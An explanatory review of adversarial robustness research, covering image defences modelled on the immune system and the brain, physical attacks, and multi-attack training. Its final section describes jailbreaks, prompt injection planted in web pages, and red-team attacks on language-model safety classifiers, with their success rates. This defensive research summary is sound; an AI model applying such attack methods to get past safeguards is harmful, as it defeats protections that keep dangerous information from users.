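
The program reaches consensus by a vote among the closest 5% of candidates, which is 50 out of 1,000 when there are ten classes with 100 candidates each. It also stores the closest 25% as "memory" for later inputs.

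The table compares RAILS on CIFAR-10 with the network it is built on and with an older defence, deep k-nearest neighbours. That defence takes a vote among the nearest training images at several layers but, unlike RAILS, does not generate new ones.

| Attack | Budget | Base network | Deep k-nearest neighbours | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.26% | 86.63% | 82% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 32.57% | 41.69% | 52.01% |
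| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 30.26% | 41.77% | 52.84% |
| Attack on the flocking step, 20 steps | 8/255 | 34.21% | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Square Attack, 30 steps | 20/255 | 53.7% | 71.3% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack, 500 iterations | No figure given | 37.81% | 64.2% | 70.6% |

RAILS is almost 20 points more accurate than the base network under PGD and about five points less accurate on clean images. The base network had already been adversarially trained, but only at 4/255. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, plain adversarial training reached 53.20% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 85.65%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but plain adversarial training achieved about as much as RAILS without extra computation at run time.

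Breeding accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test on 2,000 images, using a single layer, switching off breeding (affinity maturation) lowered robust accuracy from 59.2% to 55.65%. Much of the gain therefore comes from a nearest-neighbour search that gives every class an equal start. Breeding also uses most of the computation, although a prediction still takes less than a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

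### Were the attacks on RAILS strong enough?

AutoAttack is a stronger test than ten steps of plain PGD, so it should reduce accuracy more. The base network was less accurate under AutoAttack (30.26%) than under PGD (32.57%), but RAILS was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack. The difference for RAILS is small enough to be chance, though it suggests that AutoAttack was no more effective than PGD against it.

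This is what one would expect if the attacks had targeted the base network and RAILS had then classified the resulting images. Hero and Rajapakse never say that any attack took its gradient through the whole defence. One passage suggests that the attacks did not, since it describes attacking images until the base network's accuracy fell to 32.57% and then applying RAILS. Searching for neighbours, mutating them at random and counting votes provide no usable gradient, so a full white-box attack would need a smooth approximation of these steps, averaged over many random draws. If the attacks targeted only the base network, the reported 52% measures how well they transfer from that network to RAILS.

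The black-box attacks were weak. AutoAttack normally runs Square Attack for 5,000 queries, but here it ran for 30 steps. Even on the base network, Square Attack left 53.7% of images correctly classified with a budget of 20/255, while PGD left 32.57% with a budget of 8/255. That Square Attack did little damage to RAILS is therefore little evidence of robustness.

The Boundary Attack result is also hard to interpret. This attack keeps only images that its target misclassifies. If it had targeted RAILS directly, RAILS should have misclassified nearly every final image, unless a distance limit ruled most of them out. Hero and Rajapakse give no such limit.

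The most informative test is the attack that the RAILS researchers designed. It corrupts the flocking step by moving the input's features away from neighbours of the true class and towards those of a wrong one. This cut RAILS's accuracy to 45.5%, although the same images did slightly less damage to the base network than PGD. A single-layer version cut RAILS's accuracy to 41.2%. Both versions target only flocking, so an attack that also targeted the breeding and the vote might reduce accuracy further.

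No independent team appears to have published a re-test of RAILS. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the same CIFAR-10 accuracies in *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)*, but this is a workshop paper by the same group, supported by DARPA's GARD programme, and it tests only PGD attacks. The reported advantage over deep k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 has also changed between versions, from 4.74 points (Hero and Rajapakse, December 2020) to 10.32 in the later paper.

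The group also compared RAILS with living cells. They immunised mice with the protein lysozyme, then exposed the animals' B cells to it again in a dish. They estimated affinity from the cells' fluorescence at five points over ten days and drew a smooth curve through the measurements, which rose, dipped and rose again. Affinity in RAILS followed the same pattern for one CIFAR-10 image. Cells exposed to an unfamiliar protein responded poorly, as did RAILS when it was given an image of a deer but started from the neighbours of a cat image. The resemblance supports the claim that RAILS imitates the biology, but it is not evidence that RAILS resists attacks, because no one was designing proteins to evade the mice's cells.

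### Does memory help?

RAILS didn't use its memory in the main accuracy tests. To test the memory separately, Hero and Rajapakse ran RAILS on some handwritten digits from the test set and stored 3,000 images that it bred. They added these to the 60,000 training images of a nearest-neighbour classifier and attacked 1,000 other digits with a budget of 60/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.5%.

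The gain of 2.3 points amounts to 23 of the 1,000 test digits. At that sample size, chance alone gives each accuracy a typical error of about 1.4 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Hero and Rajapakse did not compare the 3,000 remembered images with 3,000 extra images made by a simpler method, such as adding noise. The gain might therefore come from having more data near the test digits rather than from anything specific to memory.

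The test also had only one round and didn't include an attacker who adapts to what the system has stored, as the spammers adapted to spam filters.

### Immunising the image

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Immune Defense*, use the metaphor in a different way. They protect the picture instead of the classifier, by changing it slightly before publication so that an attack applied to it later will fail. If g is the attack, x is the protected image and y is its true class, the defender looks for an x that keeps both

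L(x, y) and L(g(x), y)

small, where L is the classifier's loss. The classifier should then get the image right both before and after the attack.

Protective changes to images worked very well against the attack the defender had prepared for. AdvGAN, a network trained to produce adversarial changes in a single pass, normally succeeded on 96.4% of CIFAR-10 images. With protective changes of at most 11/255, its success rate fell to zero. But the same protected images stopped only 0.7% of the successful attacks by AdvGAN++, a closely related method. A version of the protection designed to work better against other attacks stopped 36% of the successful AdvGAN++ attacks, and between 78% and 96% of those by three other methods. This version needed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for an attacker.

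All five attacks in the experiments used a trained generator that applies a fixed rule to each image. None ran a new search on the protected image, as PGD would. An attacker who does so acts after the defender and can look for the decision boundary nearest to the protected image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may detect and disrupt the protective changes. The method also requires the defender to handle the image first and to know its class, so it can't protect a camera that photographs a road sign.

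### Defences modelled on the brain

Other researchers draw on the brain. Habibi and colleagues report that a network of coupled oscillators kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison, by Amini and colleagues, kept 75.28%, though that network was tested with the standard version of AutoAttack. The oscillator network used no adversarial training and took about 1/358 of the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues needed for their largest run.

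Each unit in the network is an arrow of fixed length that rotates and pulls its neighbours towards its own direction. If an attack disturbs a few units, the others may pull them back. Before the network learns the classes, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences and averaged the gradient over 20 draws. This version includes only the two forms of Auto-PGD, not AutoAttack's other two attacks.

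Habibi and colleagues also tried images made with PGD on an ordinary network, ResNet-50. These lowered accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the white-box attack did. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues point to evidence that the gradient is useful, including Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.81%, but they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

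The results on the transferred images also cast doubt on the benefit of the prediction stage. It raised the oscillator network's accuracy by almost 12 points under AutoAttack, from 64.98% to 76.63%, but by less than four points against the transferred images, from 67.05% to 70.59%.

The robustness depends heavily on how many dimensions the network's arrows can rotate in. When Habibi and colleagues increased this from two to four, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that two-dimensional arrows are too tightly coupled for an attack to move them separately. Their experiments don't rule out the possibility that the two-dimensional network only appears robust because it gives attacks a less useful gradient.

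The brain also responds slightly differently when it sees the same thing twice. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether such noise could be useful. They measured how attacks changed the values inside a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They then added random noise with the same pattern, strongest in the directions the attacks had pushed them, and retrained the later layers to cope with it.

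With a budget of 0.10 per pixel, or about 25/255, the network kept 54% accuracy under Auto-PGD when it used patterned noise, compared with 26% for the same amount of unpatterned noise. Noise patterned on one gradient-based attack worked about equally well against the others, so the network did not need prior exposure to each one. However, stronger noise lowered clean accuracy. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradient, the patterned noise helped much less, and only at the largest budgets. Part of its benefit may therefore come from disturbing the attacker's gradient.

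*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) replaces the usual training algorithm with a rule closer to how neurons learn. It tests the trained network with FGSM, a single-step attack, and PGD, and reports a more gradual loss of accuracy under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had already found that a network can learn to withstand FGSM and still fail against PGD, so the FGSM result doesn't show that the decision boundary has moved.

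### Immune cells have a boundary too

A pathogen changes by random mutation, and most of its failed variants die out. A white-box attacker can calculate gradients, copy the whole defence and test attacks on it in private until one works. An animal can also fall ill and recover while its immune response develops, but a classifier usually has to handle an attack correctly the first time.

Natural immunity has a weakness that resembles an adversarial example, even though pathogens don't plan their attacks. Rademaker, Bengio and François studied this weakness in T cells, another kind of immune cell, in *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making* (*Physical Review X*, 2019). T cells inspect protein fragments on the surfaces of other cells. Fragments from a pathogen tend to stay attached to the T cell's receptor longer than the body's own fragments do. The T cell therefore behaves like a classifier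 whose input is a mixture of binding times, with a decision boundary between responding and ignoring.

In the models Rademaker and colleagues studied, a fragment has to stay attached through a series of chemical steps before it helps to activate the cell. Some of the earlier steps also produce a signal that weakens the response to every fragment present. A fragment that detaches at once has little effect, but one that stays almost long enough triggers this signal while doing little to activate the cell, so it can stop the cell from responding to a real pathogen beside it.

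Rademaker and colleagues applied gradient-based attacks from machine learning to these models and reproduced the interference that weakly binding fragments cause. In one class of models, the most disruptive fragments were those just short of the boundary, which agrees with experiments on real immune cells. Models with a more sharply nonlinear response did not have this weakness, and the researchers used this idea to build a filter that protects neural networks against small perturbations.

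Some viruses may benefit from such interference. In 1994 Klenerman and colleagues reported that naturally occurring variants of an HIV protein can suppress human T cells' response to the original form.

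## What happens when the attack is not the kind the defence expected?

Most of the defences described so far assume one kind of change, usually a shift of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. An attacker can instead change a few pixels completely, warp the picture slightly, or put a sticker on an object before a camera photographs it. A network with a wide margin against the expected change may have only a narrow margin against these attacks.

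### Boxes and balls

In two dimensions, the points within ℓ∞ distance 1 of a centre form a square box, and the points within ℓ2 distance 1 form a disc that just fits inside it. The disc covers 79% of the box, but the equivalent ball covers 52% in three dimensions and only 0.25% in ten. Most of the box's volume is then outside the ball, towards the corners, which in d dimensions are at an ℓ2 distance of √d from the centre.

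A box of 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image lets each value change by up to 0.03, and its corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the image. A ball with the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 doesn't reach those corners, but it extends past the sides of the box because an attacker can change a single value by the whole 0.5, which is 16 times what the box allows. The ℓ1 distance adds up all the changes, and its usual limit of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels completely white.

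Two linear classifiers can have the same ℓ∞ margin but very different ℓ2 and ℓ1 margins. In this example, classifiers P and Q each take 100 input values and give a certain image a score of 1. P uses only one value, with a weight of 10, while Q uses all 100, with a weight of 0.1 each. An attacker who changes every value by t can lower either score by 10t, so both ℓ∞ margins are 0.1, and P and Q can't be distinguished by a test that uses only ℓ∞. In ℓ2, P's margin is still 0.1, but Q's is 1, because the attacker has to spread the change over all the values. In ℓ1, P's margin is 0.1 and Q's is 10.

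Real networks can differ in the same way. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) trained networks only on ℓ∞ attacks and tested them on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. In one design, two overlapping convolutions replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack barely changed, from 37.1% to 37.6%, but it rose from 28.9% to 40.2% under ℓ2 attack and from 8.8% to 18.6% under ℓ1 attack.

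### Accuracy under unexpected changes

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 12 kinds of attack. The table shows some results for one network trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and another trained on ℓ2 changes of 0.5.

| Attack | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
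| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| ReColor (shifts colours) | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Snow (adds snowflakes) | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| StAdv (moves pixels slightly) | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all 12 for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

StAdv does so much damage because shifting an edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the brightness values beside it by far more than 8/255, even though the picture looks the same. Rotating the whole picture also moves pixels, but the attacker can choose only the angle, while StAdv can move each pixel separately.

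A defence can also fail when the attack is of the expected kind but changes the input by more or less than expected. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one budget, or maximum size of change, carries over poorly to others. Training at a large budget lowers accuracy on clean images and under small attacks, while training at a small budget leaves the network vulnerable to large attacks.

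Talluri found a similar gap in ten RobustBench models. Their accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several distance measures than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst measure. ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to the models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

The most favourable recent results come from fine-tuning, where a network trained on a large collection of images is trained further on a small one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 such networks on six small datasets, using only ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. It tested them on clean images, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. On two of the datasets, the best network kept more than 80% accuracy on every test. The network that did best across all six datasets averaged about 66%. Networks that did well on one test also tended to do well on the others, so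 some robustness carries over, at least between these fairly similar tests. The study did not include attacks such as StAdv.

### MultiRobustBench

Accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare, because one budget may be harder to withstand than another. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores each model by dividing its accuracy by that of a network trained specifically against the same attack, then multiplying by 100. The ℓ∞-trained network in the table above would score 100 × 59.4/70.0, or about 85, on the ℓ2 attack.

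Researchers tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The best average score was 67.76, but when each model was scored on its worst attack, the best score was only 3.30. Random guessing among the ten classes would have scored higher on that measure. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to withstand. On elastic attacks, which warp the image, the best model scored 38.48.

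The model with the best average had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but a model trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million generated images, came close, averaging 65.44. In separate experiments, generated images again raised the average score but barely changed the worst score. Larger networks often did worse on both measures, possibly because they fitted the training attack too closely. More data and larger networks helped set the CIFAR-10 record against ℓ∞ attacks, so improving that record doesn't necessarily improve defence against other attacks.

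The 2025 results were no better in the worst case. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared ten networks, including some with extra measures against unfamiliar attacks, and the best classified only 8.4% of images correctly under all 12 attacks.

### Stickers, patches and clothing

A sticker covers a small area, but the attacker can print anything on it. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 values by the full brightness range, so the total change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 8.7. However, the printed pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

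Researchers have shown that physical objects can carry adversarial attacks. According to Communications of the ACM, students at MIT printed a toy turtle in 2018 that an image classifier misidentified as a rifle from various directions. In 2019 Kaidi Xu and colleagues reported a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from YOLOv2, a widely used object detector. It succeeded 57% of the time in physical tests, compared with 74% when they added the pattern to images digitally. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

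The broadest test on commercial cars gave much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide the signs from four recent car models. They reproduced three published attacks and designed each sticker using two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' software. They drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and repeated each test three times.

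Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and both succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred between models in the original studies. Those earlier transfer rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work on a car. One of the two successful stickers used a method with an original rate of 18.9%, while the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

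Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still registered it when they drove past its position a minute later, although the researchers had removed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten independent moments and the attack has a 90% chance of working at each, it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding the sign at all ten. Memory makes a fake sign more likely to work, because the sign has to fool the car only once. With a 10% chance at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds 65% of the time.

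Memory can't explain all the failures, though. The car without it resisted every sticker, and the car that two stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter as well. The tests also provide little evidence about an attacker who obtains a car's software and designs a sticker for it.

All of these results come from researchers' own trials, not from attacks on people using the systems. Bruce Draper, then manager of DARPA's GARD programme, told Communications of the ACM that nothing in the real world had yet given him nightmares. One approach GARD planned to test was combining several sensors and checking that they agree, so that an attacker would have to deceive all of them consistently.

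### Certificates against patches

A defender can prove that a patch of limited size won't change a classifier's answer. In a method Levine and Feizi published in 2020, the classifier votes on the image's class from one narrow strip at a time, and the class with the most votes is the answer. A small patch touches only a few strips, so it can change only a few votes.

Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and each strip is 4 pixels wide. One strip starts at each column, wrapping around at the right edge, and each strip gives one vote, for a total of 32. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, it moves all eight votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. If the lead is more than 16 votes, no patch of that width can change the answer, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever is printed on it.

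Levine and Feizi certified about 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5-pixel patches, and their classifier had a clean accuracy of about 83.8%. It loses some clean accuracy because a narrow strip of the image often doesn't show enough of the object.

The certificate depends on the assumed size and number of patches. In the example, two patches far apart can touch 16 strips and turn even a unanimous vote into a 16–16 tie, so no image can be certified against them. A single patch 13 pixels wide has the same effect. A certificate for a sticker on a road sign must also allow for the sticker taking up more of the image as the car approaches.

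### Training on several kinds of change

The defender can train on more than one kind of attack. One way is to generate ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks for each image and train on whichever gives the highest loss. Averaging the three losses usually preserves more clean accuracy but protects less well against the worst attack. Picking one attack at random for each batch of images is much faster. Researchers usually report union accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every attack in the set.

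Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor attacks. Training on the worst attack took 61 hours and gave a union accuracy of 37.4%. Choosing attacks at random took 13 hours and gave 30.8%.

Training a network against one kind of attack can also weaken its robustness to another. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that a single pass through the data, training on ℓ1 attacks, removed much of an ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ∞ robustness. They identified ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as the main conflict because protection against both largely covers ℓ2 as well. A linear classifier that withstands any ℓ1 change up to 12 and any ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 must also withstand any ℓ2 change up to √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61, which is more than the usual budget of 0.5.

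The RAMP training method takes the images that the network still classifies correctly under one kind of attack and penalises the network for giving them different probabilities under the other. It also mixes in useful parts of the updates from ordinary training. RAMP reached a union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet for the three distance measures. Its union accuracy was 26.1% against a set of attacks not used in training.

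Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different kinds of input. They train one network on ℓ1 attacks and another on ℓ∞ attacks, then train a smooth path of intermediate networks between the two sets of weights. From this path they select four specialist networks, one for clean images and one for each of the three measures. In the layers that matter most for robustness, a router sends each input to one specialist.

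An attacker could alter an image so that the router picks the wrong specialist. Zhang and Wang therefore accept only specialists that are reasonably robust to all three types of attack. In tests with AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, their system kept 28.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, 36.5% under ℓ2 and 19.7% under ℓ∞, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 58.3%. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three attacks, can't exceed 19.7%, but it was 2.37 points higher than that of the best earlier method they tested. The router's choice changes in jumps, which can hide the gradients that many attacks follow, so an attack designed for the router might lower these figures.

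The list of attacks used in training keeps growing. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses 21. Training on a list of any length gives no guarantee against an attack that nobody has thought to include.

### Updating a defence after deployment

*Position* (2024) argues that researchers should stop treating a deployed model as fixed and plan for what happens after an attack succeeds. Its proposed goal, continual adaptive robustness, is to keep the model robust against known attacks and update it quickly when a new one appears.

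The definition sets two limits on the model's loss under the worst known attack. Normally the loss must stay below a strict limit, δ_known. For a grace period Δt after the defender discovers a new attack, it may rise to a looser limit, δ_unknown. A defender might accept an error rate of 60% under known attacks and 80% during the week after a new one is discovered. A model whose error rate reaches 95% under the new attack fails, even if an update repairs it the next day. A model whose error rate is still 75% after the week also fails.

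Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by introducing four attacks in turn. The table shows what happened when they updated the network using only the newest attack.

| Latest training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
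| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

The network learned to resist StAdv but lost almost all of that resistance within two updates. Including the old attacks in each update reduces this forgetting. When the researchers chose among all the known attacks, favouring those the network handled worst, the final union accuracy was 29.4%.

They also added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores. They proved that the gap between the losses under two attacks is at most about

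M(D₁ + D₂),

where M measures how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and D₁ and D₂ are the average largest distances by which each attack can move them. Lowering both distances keeps the losses close together. Training can directly lower the distance only for attacks the defender knows, so the theorem promises nothing about a new one. In practice the penalty often helped there too. After training on ℓ2 attacks alone, accuracy under StAdv was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it.

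With both the penalty and the old attacks, final union accuracy was 34.9% after 26.9 hours of training in total. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took more than twice as long and reached a union accuracy 2.5 points higher. The penalty isn't the main reason for the time saved, since updating on the worst known attack without it took about 26.8 hours in total and reached 36.0%. The penalty makes the initial training slower but the updates faster, at about three hours each compared with four to eight and a half. On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

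### Is this immune memory?

Continual updating comes closer to immune memory than RAILS does, since RAILS stored images it had bred and gained only 2.3 points from them. An updated network can keep much of its resistance to an old attack while it learns a new one, and learning one attack sometimes protects against another. In the table above, training on ℓ∞ raised accuracy under ℓ2 from 45.5% to 70.5%. Learning one attack can also weaken resistance to another, as when training on StAdv cut accuracy under ℓ∞ from 28.4% to 6.1%.

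The network doesn't retain this resistance by itself, however. The defender has to notice the new attack, reproduce it, and keep training the network on the old ones. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) points out that retraining on every past attack takes more resources as the list grows, and it tries to replace the stored attacks with artificial stand-ins. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes a defence that adapts from a few examples of each new attack and uses little memory. Its performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew, and the paper suggests that a system might eventually have seen enough kinds of attack to need few further updates. That would be close to lasting immunity, but the later attacks in the test may have resembled the earlier ones, whereas an attacker who knew what the system had learned would look for a different kind.

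## Does the approach carry over to language models and game-playing systems?

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but she can change text only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens.

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while translating the sentence into French changes nearly every token and keeps the meaning. There is no agreed distance within which a text's meaning stays the same, so there is no natural equivalent of the 8/255 budget. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a basic problem for adversarial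 training, which requires the defender to know what changes the attacker may make. People can often judge whether one rewording still makes the same request, but they can't list all such rewordings in advance.

Researchers who work on text therefore often measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how far it moves the input. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues measured the margin for spam by the effort required of the spammer. For language models, the measure may be computing time, the number of attempts or hours of human work.

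The most important boundary for a language model is often the one between requests it answers and requests it refuses. It isn't always clear which side a request belongs on. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human judges often disagree about whether a reply breaks a safety policy, for example when it gives general information about a forbidden activity but few practical details.

### Safety classifiers

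Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get past this training. A developer can add a separate classifier that labels text "harmful" or "harmless" and blocks the harmful text.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system of this kind from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They start with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. Its section on chemical weapons forbids purifying restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and replies for each topic. Other programs translate and reword the examples and generate attacks based on known jailbreaks, so the training data include attacked inputs, as in adversarial training. The researchers also add many harmless texts to reduce false alarms.

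One classifier checks the request. After each token the model writes, a second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate conversations.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a strict threshold. They gave testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to all ten. About 183 active testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. None found such a method, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in practice.

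They then built a more practical system for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and new thresholds. Automated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 in the sample, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human testers had attacked only the prototype, so their result and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The automated attempts also didn't adapt to the new classifiers as a determined attacker would.

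*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. It first applies a linear probe, which uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of numbers the language model has already produced while writing. This adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the reply together, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

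The table compares this system with earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the testers' target questions.

| System | Relative added computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
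| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The approach clearly saves computation, but its gain in security is less certain. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing no more than one. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the probe was added.

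Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a method that worked on all eight target questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods for the version with a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and substantial effort. Researchers have defeated many published safeguards for language models with adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) calls detecting malicious text "a hard position for the defender" because the attacker moves last.

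*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, also discusses running a check that uses little compute before one that uses a lot. It traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in photographs, whose fast first layer rejected most of the image regions that contained nothing of interest.

### Do larger models resist attacks better?

Larger language models are generally more capable, which might make them harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this with two families of open models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. An automated attack then added a short string of tokens to each text, and the researchers counted how often this changed a correct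 answer. In two of the tasks, the added tokens could not change the true class. The researchers checked a random sample from the other four by hand.

Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When models had to judge which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

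Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers it. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total. They also resisted added text better when its position differed slightly from the one used in training, but no model resisted it reliably when the position was very different.

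Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. If the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needs more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size they studied. It shrank as the models grew, so the advantage might eventually pass to the defender, but only if the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

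*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger models take more resources to attack but do not become correspondingly more robust. In image models, size has improved robustness when combined with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues cite a network with about a billion parameters that keeps 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 62.3% for the best model in Reznik and colleagues' list.

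### Does longer reasoning help?

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning protects two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from adversarial attacks. They did not train the models on the attacks or warn them that an attack was coming.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried, for example, to make the model answer "42". More attack text or more attempts usually raised the attack's success rate, but for a fixed amount of attacker effort, the rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose first, perhaps because a model with very little time to reason could not follow the attacker's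 instructions either. When the researchers planted misleading instructions on a web page that the model had to read, longer reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

These tasks have clear rules, and the benefit largely disappeared where the rules were ambiguous. On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker that could rephrase the request succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grading program and the model's own policy, which allowed the model to answer some of the reworded requests.

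Longer reasoning also made o1-preview harder for human testers to attack, though attacks still succeeded. Forty testers attacked the model at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried successful attacks from each level on the others, the attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

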